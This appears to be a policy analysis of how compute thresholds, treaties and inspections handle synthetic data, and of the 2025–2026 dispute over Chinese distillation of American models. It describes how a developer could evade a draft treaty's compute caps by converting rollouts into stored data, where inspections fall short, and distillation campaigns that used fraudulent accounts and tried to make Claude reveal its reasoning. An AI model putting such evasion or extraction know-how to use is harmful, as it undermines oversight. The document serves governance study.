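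### Rollouts and stored data under the draft treaty

Definitions matter more in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, because it would ban large training runs instead of attaching duties to them. The ban would apply above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need approval. Post-training would have a lower cap of $10^{23}$ FLOP, and it includes any further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

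Rollouts appear to fall inside the draft's definition of a training run, which is any process that optimises a model's parameters. The draft names reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play" as kinds of training run, and in both the model alternates between producing attempts and learning from them. If the whole loop is one process that optimises parameters, then the compute used for inference within it counts. A developer might argue that the inference steps change no parameters, so the draft should state whether they count.

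Stored synthetic data appears to fall outside the draft's definition of training. Using an existing model to generate and store text doesn't optimise anything, and the text may never be used for training. The draft lists "data generation" among frontier methods, but this probably doesn't change the result, because the definition containing that list excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, and developers usually generate data by prompting a model. Even if the list does cover data generation, that doesn't add the inference compute to a training run's FLOP total.

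The 400-billion-parameter model would be illegal whether or not inspectors counted the compute used to generate its data, since training alone takes $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. For a smaller project, such as the 100-billion-parameter model in the background section, whether the authorities may approve it at all depends on how they count that compute.

A developer could also turn counted rollouts into uncounted data. Take an existing model with 100 billion parameters and a reinforcement-learning run of 200 billion tokens. At about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token, rollouts included, the run takes $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, twice the post-training cap. Instead, the developer has the model write the 200 billion tokens as ordinary inference, keeps the best 1% and trains the model to imitate them:

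$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{9}) = 1.2 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is below the threshold for reporting a run. Even eight such rounds would total just under $10^{22}$ FLOP. The model would probably improve less than in the original run, because it would learn only at the end of each round. But the developer would have moved nearly all of the computation outside the treaty's scope.

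The draft covers runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP well. The developer must give the treaty's technical body all the training code and data in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. They could refuse a run because its data came from months of inference, and the technical body may request further documents, which could include a record of that inference. Such runs may also use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could leave large-scale data generation off that list. The draft is weaker on small runs that use very good data, because they need neither a report nor an approved technique.

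Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the permitted level to improve as algorithms and data get better. They set their ban slightly below the compute of leading models in 2025 partly to leave a safety margin for this improvement, and they would restrict research into more efficient training. But a developer can generate more data with a known method without new research, so the margin could shrink even if everyone obeyed the research rules.

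Under the draft, the director-general could lower the FLOP thresholds immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. Longer changes would need the approval of the executive council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A lower reporting threshold would cover the eight rounds in the example, but also many harmless small projects. Counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, as the EU does, would be more precise, but inspectors would have to check a developer's account of inference that may have happened long before the training run and in another country.

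### Objections to counting compute

The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. It uses training compute because this combines model size and the amount of training in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but think nobody can confidently predict them before training.

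Synthetic data weakens the case for counting compute less than it may seem. A developer that stores a dataset before training begins can also know by then how much inference compute went into making it. The total is harder to calculate, but it is still available when a regulator needs it. The main exception is old customer conversations, because the developer may not have recorded which model wrote them.

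*Three challenges facing compute-based AI policies* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, makes the more fundamental criticism that compute is becoming a less dependable basis for AI rules. In distillation, for example, a student model such as DistilBERT can nearly match its teacher after far less training. If a rule leaves out the teacher's compute, such a student looks far weaker than it is, but if the rule includes it, even a poor student looks as capable as its teacher. Neither total measures what the student can do, and a better definition of training compute won't solve that.

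Counting inference also attributes the same computation to several models when they train on the same data. DeepSeek trained seven models on its 800,000 examples. Under the EU's rule, all the compute used to generate a private dataset counts toward each model that trains on the whole dataset. That works for deciding whether one model deserves attention, but not for a treaty that measured each country's compute use by adding up its models, because the total could be several times the compute actually used. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one assembly at a time.

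The opposite complaint is that the rules leave out too much compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that ambiguities in how developers count compute create loopholes. The most obvious loopholes in the EU's rule are the exemptions for the compute behind a developer's own published data and for the compute used to train a teacher model. The first would be easy to close, since a developer knows what data it generated. Closing the second would be harder to justify, because the critics' objection about distillation would apply.

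The exemption for evaluations and safety tests can also be useful. If a rule counted all computation connected with a model, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to skip some of these tests, even though regulators want them.

The level of the threshold is a separate problem. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Raising it tenfold would leave many models below it, but the dispute over synthetic data would then arise for larger models.

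### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a control that doesn't depend on counting FLOP. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This and the other measures he proposed went further than his call in September for the industry to slow down. He had then asked for outside evaluators and for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already put much of the September proposal into law. Amodei opposes a general pause.

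During the waiting period, customers could presumably use the new model, but its developer could not use it to write code or, on a natural reading, training data for the successor. The restriction would depend on whether inference went into the next model, regardless of the amount, so it is closer to the purpose test in recital 111 than to the arithmetic in paragraph 120.

A waiting period would also have the weakness of a purpose test. If a model served customers during a 90-day wait, the developer could train on those conversations as soon as the wait ended. Unless the law excluded data generated during that period, the wait would delay the use of the data without reducing it. The delay would still be useful if outside testers used it to find problems before the developer trained a successor on the model's output.

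Lawmakers would need to decide what makes a model "much stronger" and what counts as helping. Reinforcement learning is the difficult case, because a model in training generates rollouts and learns from them minutes later. If each updated version counted as a new model, a 60-day wait would stop reinforcement learning, which would contradict the proposal's opposition to a general pause. The wait would therefore have to begin when a training run ends, and a developer could postpone it by keeping the run going.

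## Checking whether inference outputs are used for training

To enforce a rule on synthetic data, inspectors must be able to find out how much text a developer's models generated and whether anyone trained on it. The main proposals for AI inspections could eventually let them measure the amount of text, and several tests can already detect training while it happens. None of the proposals would let inspectors reliably trace text from inference to training, so they would do best to check when a developer is about to train.

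*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how such inspections might work. It adapts a framework that the IAEA uses and describes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

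### Declaring chips and workloads

Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting", which resembles the annual balance at a reprocessing plant. Inspectors work out how much computing a developer's chips could have done and subtract the work they can confirm:

$$\text{unexplained chip-hours} = \text{available chip-hours} - \text{chip-hours of confirmed work}$$

If little is left over, the developer can't have carried out a large hidden project on those chips.

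The developer first declares its chips, and inspectors count them and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed access (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and concluded that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden chips is the first task to become infeasible. They note that Epoch AI has located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked just for large sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

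Next, the developer keeps a register of what the chips did. For inference, the register would need to include the model version, prompts, outputs and the random numbers used to choose words. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing this would add around 0.01% to the cost of inference.

Privacy is the larger obstacle, because prompts can contain medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer give inspectors a list of hashes, which are short codes calculated from each conversation. Inspectors would pick some at random, and the developer would store only those conversations. Another suggestion is to delete everything after a few days. Either would let inspectors check that the inference took place. But a developer may train on a conversation years later, when inspectors would have no original to compare with the training data.

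### Re-running a sample

Inspectors then choose declared requests at random and run them again on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the requests are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This holds whether the developer declared a million requests or a billion. Inspectors at a spent fuel pond need larger samples because they may be looking for two dummy assemblies among 500. Inspectors of AI requests would have to give long requests more weight when sampling, since a few of them can account for much of the computation.

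An honest developer's answers may still fail to match. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a model can give different outputs to the same prompt on the same hardware because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and so does adding another 0.4. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks, which every later word then depends on.

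The widely used inference programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted a remedy for this problem, according to *LLM-42*. *DiFR* (2025) instead gives the developer and the inspector the same random numbers and allows for small differences in rounding. It found this highly effective at detecting even subtle errors in how a provider runs a model, but it did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference.

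The two sides also need to choose words by exactly the same procedure. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, another inference program. When only one word remains possible, Ollama doesn't use a random number, but an inspector's program might. From then on, the two programs would use different random numbers, and their answers could differ even though nobody had cheated.

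### Delivered, kept or both

A successful re-run shows that the declared model produces the declared text. It does not show what the developer did with the text afterwards.

Suppose a register shows that a model generated 7 trillion tokens in a month, of which 6 trillion went to customers and 1 trillion went into an internal dataset. Inspectors could compare the first figure with records of the data leaving the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) proposes "digital perimeters" for this purpose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes these as a way to commit a developer to a record of a cluster's traffic, and proposes its own method for recording everything that enters or leaves.

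A developer can deliver an answer and still keep a copy, so the amounts delivered and kept can add up to more than the model wrote. An inspector therefore can't subtract deliveries from the model's total output to find how much text the developer still has.

Stored text also takes up very little space. At about four bytes per token, 7 trillion tokens occupy 28 terabytes. That would fill 14 two-terabyte drives, which would cost $1,260 at the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 per drive. Sending the text out evenly over a month would require about 11 megabytes a second, whereas the connections between AI servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second.

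Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate with the outside. For example, the chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with other groups. This would make it impractical for the groups to train a large model together, because they would have to exchange huge amounts of data about parameter changes. The limit would still let ordinary text through, because Scher and Thiergart want to permit inference. It would therefore not stop synthetic data from leaving the building.

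Koopmanschap and Barten list 34 kinds of measure, none of which accounts for stored outputs. The best evidence may come from staff, because someone has to choose the training data. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but can't say how well these would work against a determined government. They expect these methods to become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a project is doing.

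### Checking the data before training

When a developer wants to train a model, inspectors can ask where the data came from. Baker and colleagues call this "data tracing". The developer explains the origin of a random sample of the data, for instance by showing where it appears in a public dataset. For synthetic data, the developer hands over the program that generated it. Inspectors could then re-run part of that program and compare the result with the register of past inference.

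Inspectors would also have to confirm that the developer trained on the data it declared. They can repeat the training from one saved version of the model to see whether this produces the next one. They can also check whether the later version predicts the most recent training examples unusually well, as a model normally does with text it has just seen. In addition, they can require the developer to use the data in a random order that it can't choose.

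Random ordering doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the rollouts don't exist when the run begins. Baker and colleagues instead suggest checking how the developer generates the rollouts, which would mean inspecting the data throughout the run.

The proposals cover the steps unevenly. The times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

| Step | Main proposals | Readiness |
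|---|---|---|
| Count declared chips | All three | Inspections could start immediately |
| Keep a register of workloads | Baker and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart | Under a year |
| Re-run samples | Baker and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart | One to five years, and needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Monitor chips' communications with secure add-on devices | All three | Two to five years |
| Account for stored outputs | None | No method |
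| Trace the origin of training data | Baker and colleagues | Outline only |

"All three" means these two and Harack and colleagues. Software for repeatable inference has improved since 2024, but *Beyond Training* still calls verification the "binding constraint" in every scenario it considers for governing inference.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors may not need to know exactly what a chip computed if they can tell whether it was training a model. Researchers call this workload classification. It relies on physical signs of the backward pass and the parameter update, which happen in training but not in inference.

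*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes an experiment with a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on previously unseen models. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power use during the parameter update, when the chip is mostly moving data.

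In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy across nine Nvidia chip models. They used readings that the chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Inspectors would need secure hardware to be sure that the operator had not altered these readings.

A power meter for a whole building may also be enough to detect training. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a building. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. They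 have not yet tested it on a real data centre. Other work with a similar cycle would also set it off, because the method detects only the rhythm.

An accurate classifier can still produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of training runs and mistook 3.06% of other workloads for training. Suppose 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips are training. The classifier would correctly flag about 990 chips and wrongly flag about 3,000, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask for records, but weak evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement because it can't show what kind of training or inference took place.

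### Why rollouts look like ordinary serving

A model generates a rollout the same way it answers a customer. The backward pass and parameter update happen only when the developer trains the model on the result. A power sensor on a chip that only generates rollouts would therefore correctly indicate inference.

This is common because rollouts take up most of the time in reinforcement learning, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports. If the same chips handle both generation and training, and generation takes 90% of each cycle, a short reading at a random moment has about a 10% chance of falling during training. With ten such readings, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made included a complete parameter update, so their 97% result doesn't show how well a single short reading would work on reinforcement learning.

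Inspectors can learn more from the surrounding activity. Gholipour and colleagues point out that customers' requests arrive unpredictably, whereas a training program sends rollout tasks in batches and often repeats them. But a company using a model to translate a library also sends requests in batches, and Cursor's rollouts come from real customers.

A more useful sign is how often the model changes. Developers usually leave a model unchanged while it serves customers, but in reinforcement learning the chips that generate rollouts keep receiving new parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes, while a batch of 4,096 rollouts of 16,000 tokens each is about a quarter of a gigabyte. Inspectors monitoring the network would therefore notice the new parameters much more easily than the rollouts. This sign appears only once training has begun.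 If a developer stores the text for later use, inspectors can't determine its purpose from the chips that generated it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two become more alike. Parameter updates will probably remain recognisable for as long as training works by changing parameters. The bigger problem for synthetic data is that even a perfectly accurate classification of workloads as training or inference doesn't show what happens to the text that inference produces.

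### What a 1% error leaves unexplained

Small percentage errors matter in compute accounting, as they do in the accounts of a large reprocessing plant. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips of the H100 class, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and uses them at 40% of that speed for 30 days:

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (2.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}) \approx 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

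An unexplained 1% is $10^{24}$ FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty would ban a training run. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP to write a token, so the unexplained computation could produce

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.4 \times 10^{11}} \approx 7 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}$$

or 7 trillion. Useful datasets can be far smaller. If DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the same model could write that many tokens almost 1,800 times over.

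Reducing the error to 1% would be hard. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of its chips varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day because of changes in temperature. Estimates of how efficiently a developer uses its chips are much less certain. If inspectors assume that chips could have run at 44% of peak speed when they actually ran at 40%, an honest developer's declared work will account for only 91% of the chip-hours. The other 9% could have performed about $10^{25}$ FLOP.

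Inference is easier to account for than training in one respect. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that a developer declares as $10^{25}$ FLOP might take $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. Chips normally don't repeat calculations this way during inference, so the declared computation should be closer to what they performed.

The European Union allows a 30% margin in compute estimates for a single model. If inspectors allowed the same margin for the whole data centre, they would leave $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP unexplained, enough for more than 200 trillion tokens.

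Baker and colleagues designed their methods to find projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They did not intend them to detect amounts as small as 1%, which in this data centre is 1,000 chips for one month. Compute accounting could therefore rule out a second frontier model hidden among the declared work, but not a large synthetic dataset.

### Whether a trained model reveals its sources

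Inspectors could also examine the finished model for traces of the text it learnt from. The best-tested method uses watermarks. At each step, a watermarking program uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, then makes the model generating the text slightly more likely to choose a favoured word. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words.

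If a quarter of the vocabulary is favoured at each step, ordinary text of $T$ tokens should contain about $0.25T$ favoured ones. For text with $g$ favoured tokens, the test score is

$$z = \frac{g-0.25\,T}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times T}}$$

In 10,000 tokens, a share of 27% instead of 25% gives a score of 4.6. Text without the watermark would score that high about twice in a million tests.

In 2024, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the words the watermark favors. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions and answers, then trained an earlier Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. With access to the trained model's parameters, they could detect the watermark when only 5% of the training text carried it. The probability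 of getting such a result by chance was below one in 100,000.

A follow-up by the same group, *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), tested the idea in pre-training. The group rewrote exam questions with a watermarking model and added them to the 10 billion tokens used to train 1-billion-parameter models. When the added questions raised a model's score on a science test by five percentage points, the watermark test gave a result that would occur by chance once in 1,000 times. This evidence is suggestive, but much weaker than the 2024 result.

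A positive watermark test is good evidence that a developer trained on a particular model's output, but a negative test is only weak evidence that it did not, since the text may have had no watermark or made up too small a share of the data to detect. A treaty could require developers to watermark everything their models generate, with keys that inspectors hold. Even then, inspectors could not use the test to determine how much text the developer had used or how much computation had gone into generating it.

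Reading the training data is not a good substitute, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing everything except numbers, they trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists. That copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In a similar experiment, a model trained on lists from a model with harmful tendencies gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

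The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, so it is not a general way to identify a teacher model. But it shows that an inspector can read every line of a dataset and miss something important that a model will learn from it. In both experiments, a record of which model wrote the data would have alerted an inspector.

### The most verifiable checkpoint

Inspectors could check synthetic data when a model generates it, while a developer stores it, or when the developer trains a model on it. Storage is the weakest checkpoint because the text fits on a few cheap drives, and an inspector who finds one copy can't rule out others.

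Generating text is easier to verify than training on it. Inspectors can confirm declared inference by re-running samples, and can roughly check the total against the number of chips and their power use, though an error of 1% is enough to miss trillions of tokens. They can't tell when the text is generated whether anyone will later train on it.

The parameter update is the easiest of the three to verify. It has a recognisable physical signature, and large runs need many chips working closely together. The developer also needs to have the data ready beforehand, so inspectors can ask where it came from before allowing the run to start. They would still need a register made when the data was generated, because the update doesn't reveal which model wrote the data or how much computation that took.

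Checks at this point work best for large training runs. The draft treaty allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about 18 days to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP, the level at which the treaty begins to require approval. Smaller runs on carefully selected synthetic data could finish sooner, and no inspector would be there to examine the data.

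## Limits on training with another developer's outputs

A company can buy access to a model run by another company, possibly in another country, and train its own model on the answers. This is unauthorised distillation if the seller has forbidden it. American companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of having done it on a large scale since late 2024.

A buyer of reactor fuel ends up with plutonium, so the United States requires its partners to get American consent before they reprocess the fuel. American AI companies similarly let customers use their models but limit what customers can build with them. OpenAI's terms of service restrict using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown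 rivals* (2026).

AI companies back up these contracts by checking who opens an account and monitoring usage for signs that someone is collecting training data. Many also hide or summarise a model's reasoning, the working text it writes before its answer.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns in private shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026) reported that OpenAI used the memo to accuse DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American capabilities.

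Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to US senators dated 10 June, it also accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026)).

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
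|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools |
| Alibaba | About 28.8 million | Software engineering, carrying out tasks in many steps |

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's total is the smallest, but some of its requests had Claude grade answers. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a grade of only a few tokens can affect which answers a model learns to give.

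Compute is an even worse guide. Suppose the replies in the Alibaba case averaged 1,000 tokens and came from a model with $10^{12}$ parameters. Writing them took

$$(2.88 \times 10^{7}) \times 10^{3} \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or 0.6% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The EU counts the inference behind private synthetic data, but the largest campaign Anthropic had found would hardly change a model's total. Measured in examples, it was 36 times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used to train R1.

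In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation (AP, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of training its new Kimi K3 model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, but did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

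On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models in breach of the terms of use. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but said the Chinese government was probably aware of what these companies were doing.

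Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of the DeepSeek models in mind, but the dates can't all be right. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. Anthropic's account logs still support the main accusation, but these errors are a reason to check the advisory's details.

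China replied the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson, who had not read the advisory, credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026)). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry also claimed that some US firms have disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies.

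The ministry is right that the technique is standard, and nobody on the American side denies it, but that doesn't answer the charge that the companies broke contracts and used fraudulent accounts. Its point about American firms is also weaker than it sounds, because it was talking about open models, which their owners offer to companies everywhere.

On 17 November, Reuters reported evidence from outside the American companies, drawn from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as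 a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't tell companies to distil American models. The records show that the practice is widespread and fairly open, but they are weaker evidence of the huge campaigns that Anthropic describes, because the published projects are small.

### How much of the gap distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

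The US security agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. The scale shows that the companies found the outputs worth the effort, but not how good their models would have been without them. To find that out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American data. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular developer.

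Some of the progress clearly has other causes. R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, became much better at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot needed a lot of computing power to train it, whatever data it used. But the agencies have a point about DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million, which leaves out whatever it spent on acquiring data.

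The argument matters partly because of American limits on chip exports. Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut those limits by letting Chinese developers build on American computing. Anthropic, which supports the limits, argues instead that Chinese progress doesn't show they have failed, since much of it came from American models, and that distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. Both can be true, because a developer with few chips benefits from each good answer it obtains but still needs chips to train on it. The public evidence supports the claim that distillation made some Chinese models cheaper and quicker to develop, but not yet the claim that it is the main reason the gap has narrowed.

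### Whether the controls work

Terms of service have often failed to stop determined competitors. The Chinese researchers who named the OpenAI models they had used evidently did not expect serious consequences, although OpenAI's exceptions may cover some of their work. An American company with assets and a reputation to lose is probably more careful. Nobody can measure this deterrent effect, because a customer who obeys the terms leaves no evidence of having considered breaking them. The terms do at least give the provider grounds for closing an account.

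Stricter account checks have not stopped large campaigns. In February Anthropic announced that it had strengthened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which it said distillers exploited most. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba began two months later and produced more exchanges than the other three combined. That campaign might have been larger without the checks, but Anthropic reports that new accounts replaced the ones it banned.

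Monitoring has been better at identifying who took the outputs than at stopping them. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Nuclear safeguards are similar in that they aim to detect a diversion and can't physically prevent one. But the IAEA starts from declared quantities and can calculate its chance of missing a dummy fuel assembly. An AI provider has no such declaration, so it can't tell how many campaigns it has missed.

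The evidence that hiding a model's reasoning hinders training on its outputs is indirect. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to make Claude write out its reasoning or to reconstruct it, which suggests that the full text is valuable and that withholding it has some effect. Anthropic doesn't say how good the reconstructions were. Final answers are useful training data even without the full reasoning, and the Shanghai researchers collected o1's answers although OpenAI hid its full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached a conclusion.

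The three US agencies recommend going further by subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful to them. A provider would need very accurate detection to do this fairly. Suppose one account in 1,000 is collecting training data, and the detector catches 99% of such accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 accounts, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999, so about ten out of eleven flagged customers would be innocent and would unknowingly pay for worse answers.

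### Where the comparison with fuel supply fails

American consent rights come from agreements between governments. A partner country that reprocesses fuel without consent breaks its agreement with the United States and risks its future supply. An AI developer's terms of service are a contract with a customer, and the developer can change them at any time. If a foreign customer breaks the terms, the developer can close the account, but its government has no agreement with the customer's government to enforce. Someone who gets the model's outputs from the customer may never have accepted the terms, whereas fuel supply agreements normally require consent before the partner passes fuel to another country.

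Fuel is also traceable. Each assembly has a serial number and can be in only one place, so the supplier and the IAEA can ask where it is. A model's answer is in both the provider's logs and the customer's files as soon as the model writes it, and either party can easily copy it. The provider can't take the answer back the way Russia takes back spent fuel from Bushehr. People also post answers on public websites, where another developer may collect them without using the model.

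A Chinese developer that distils an American model may publish its own model for anyone to download. Just Security cites research that other Chinese developers then adopt the extracted capabilities, which penalties against the first company can't easily reach. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents also found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). A country that puts foreign reactor fuel to military use breaks an explicit pledge of peaceful use, and inspectors look for such use. No similar pledge or inspections exist for model outputs.

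Consent rights are meant to limit who can obtain bomb material, whereas a ban on training competing models protects the seller's business. The ban covers a harmless rival to ChatGPT but not a dangerous model that competes with nobody, although other clauses may forbid that. The seller can also exempt any customer it chooses. A treaty on AI development could not rely on such terms, because the sellers would decide what counted as a violation.

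The sellers' claim to the text is open to dispute. Johnson notes that American companies trained their models largely on other people's writing and code, and several lawsuits accuse them of taking it without consent or payment. That doesn't excuse using fraudulent accounts, but it makes it harder to persuade other countries that training on someone else's text is theft.

### Bills and talks

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act* would give private terms of service some government backing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026. The government would have 180 days to identify foreign entities that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on American models, and would put them on a public list. Officials would then vote on whether to restrict exports to them. The president could also choose whether to freeze their property, and Just Security describes this discretion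 as useful for bargaining. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received the text as a proposed amendment to another bill.

As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill treats training that follows the model owner's terms as legitimate and distinct from an attack. A company could therefore change what a federal sanctions law covers by editing its terms. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports this objection and a sensible alternative, which is to define an attack as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Critics also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, so that the list doesn't depend on accusations from competitors.

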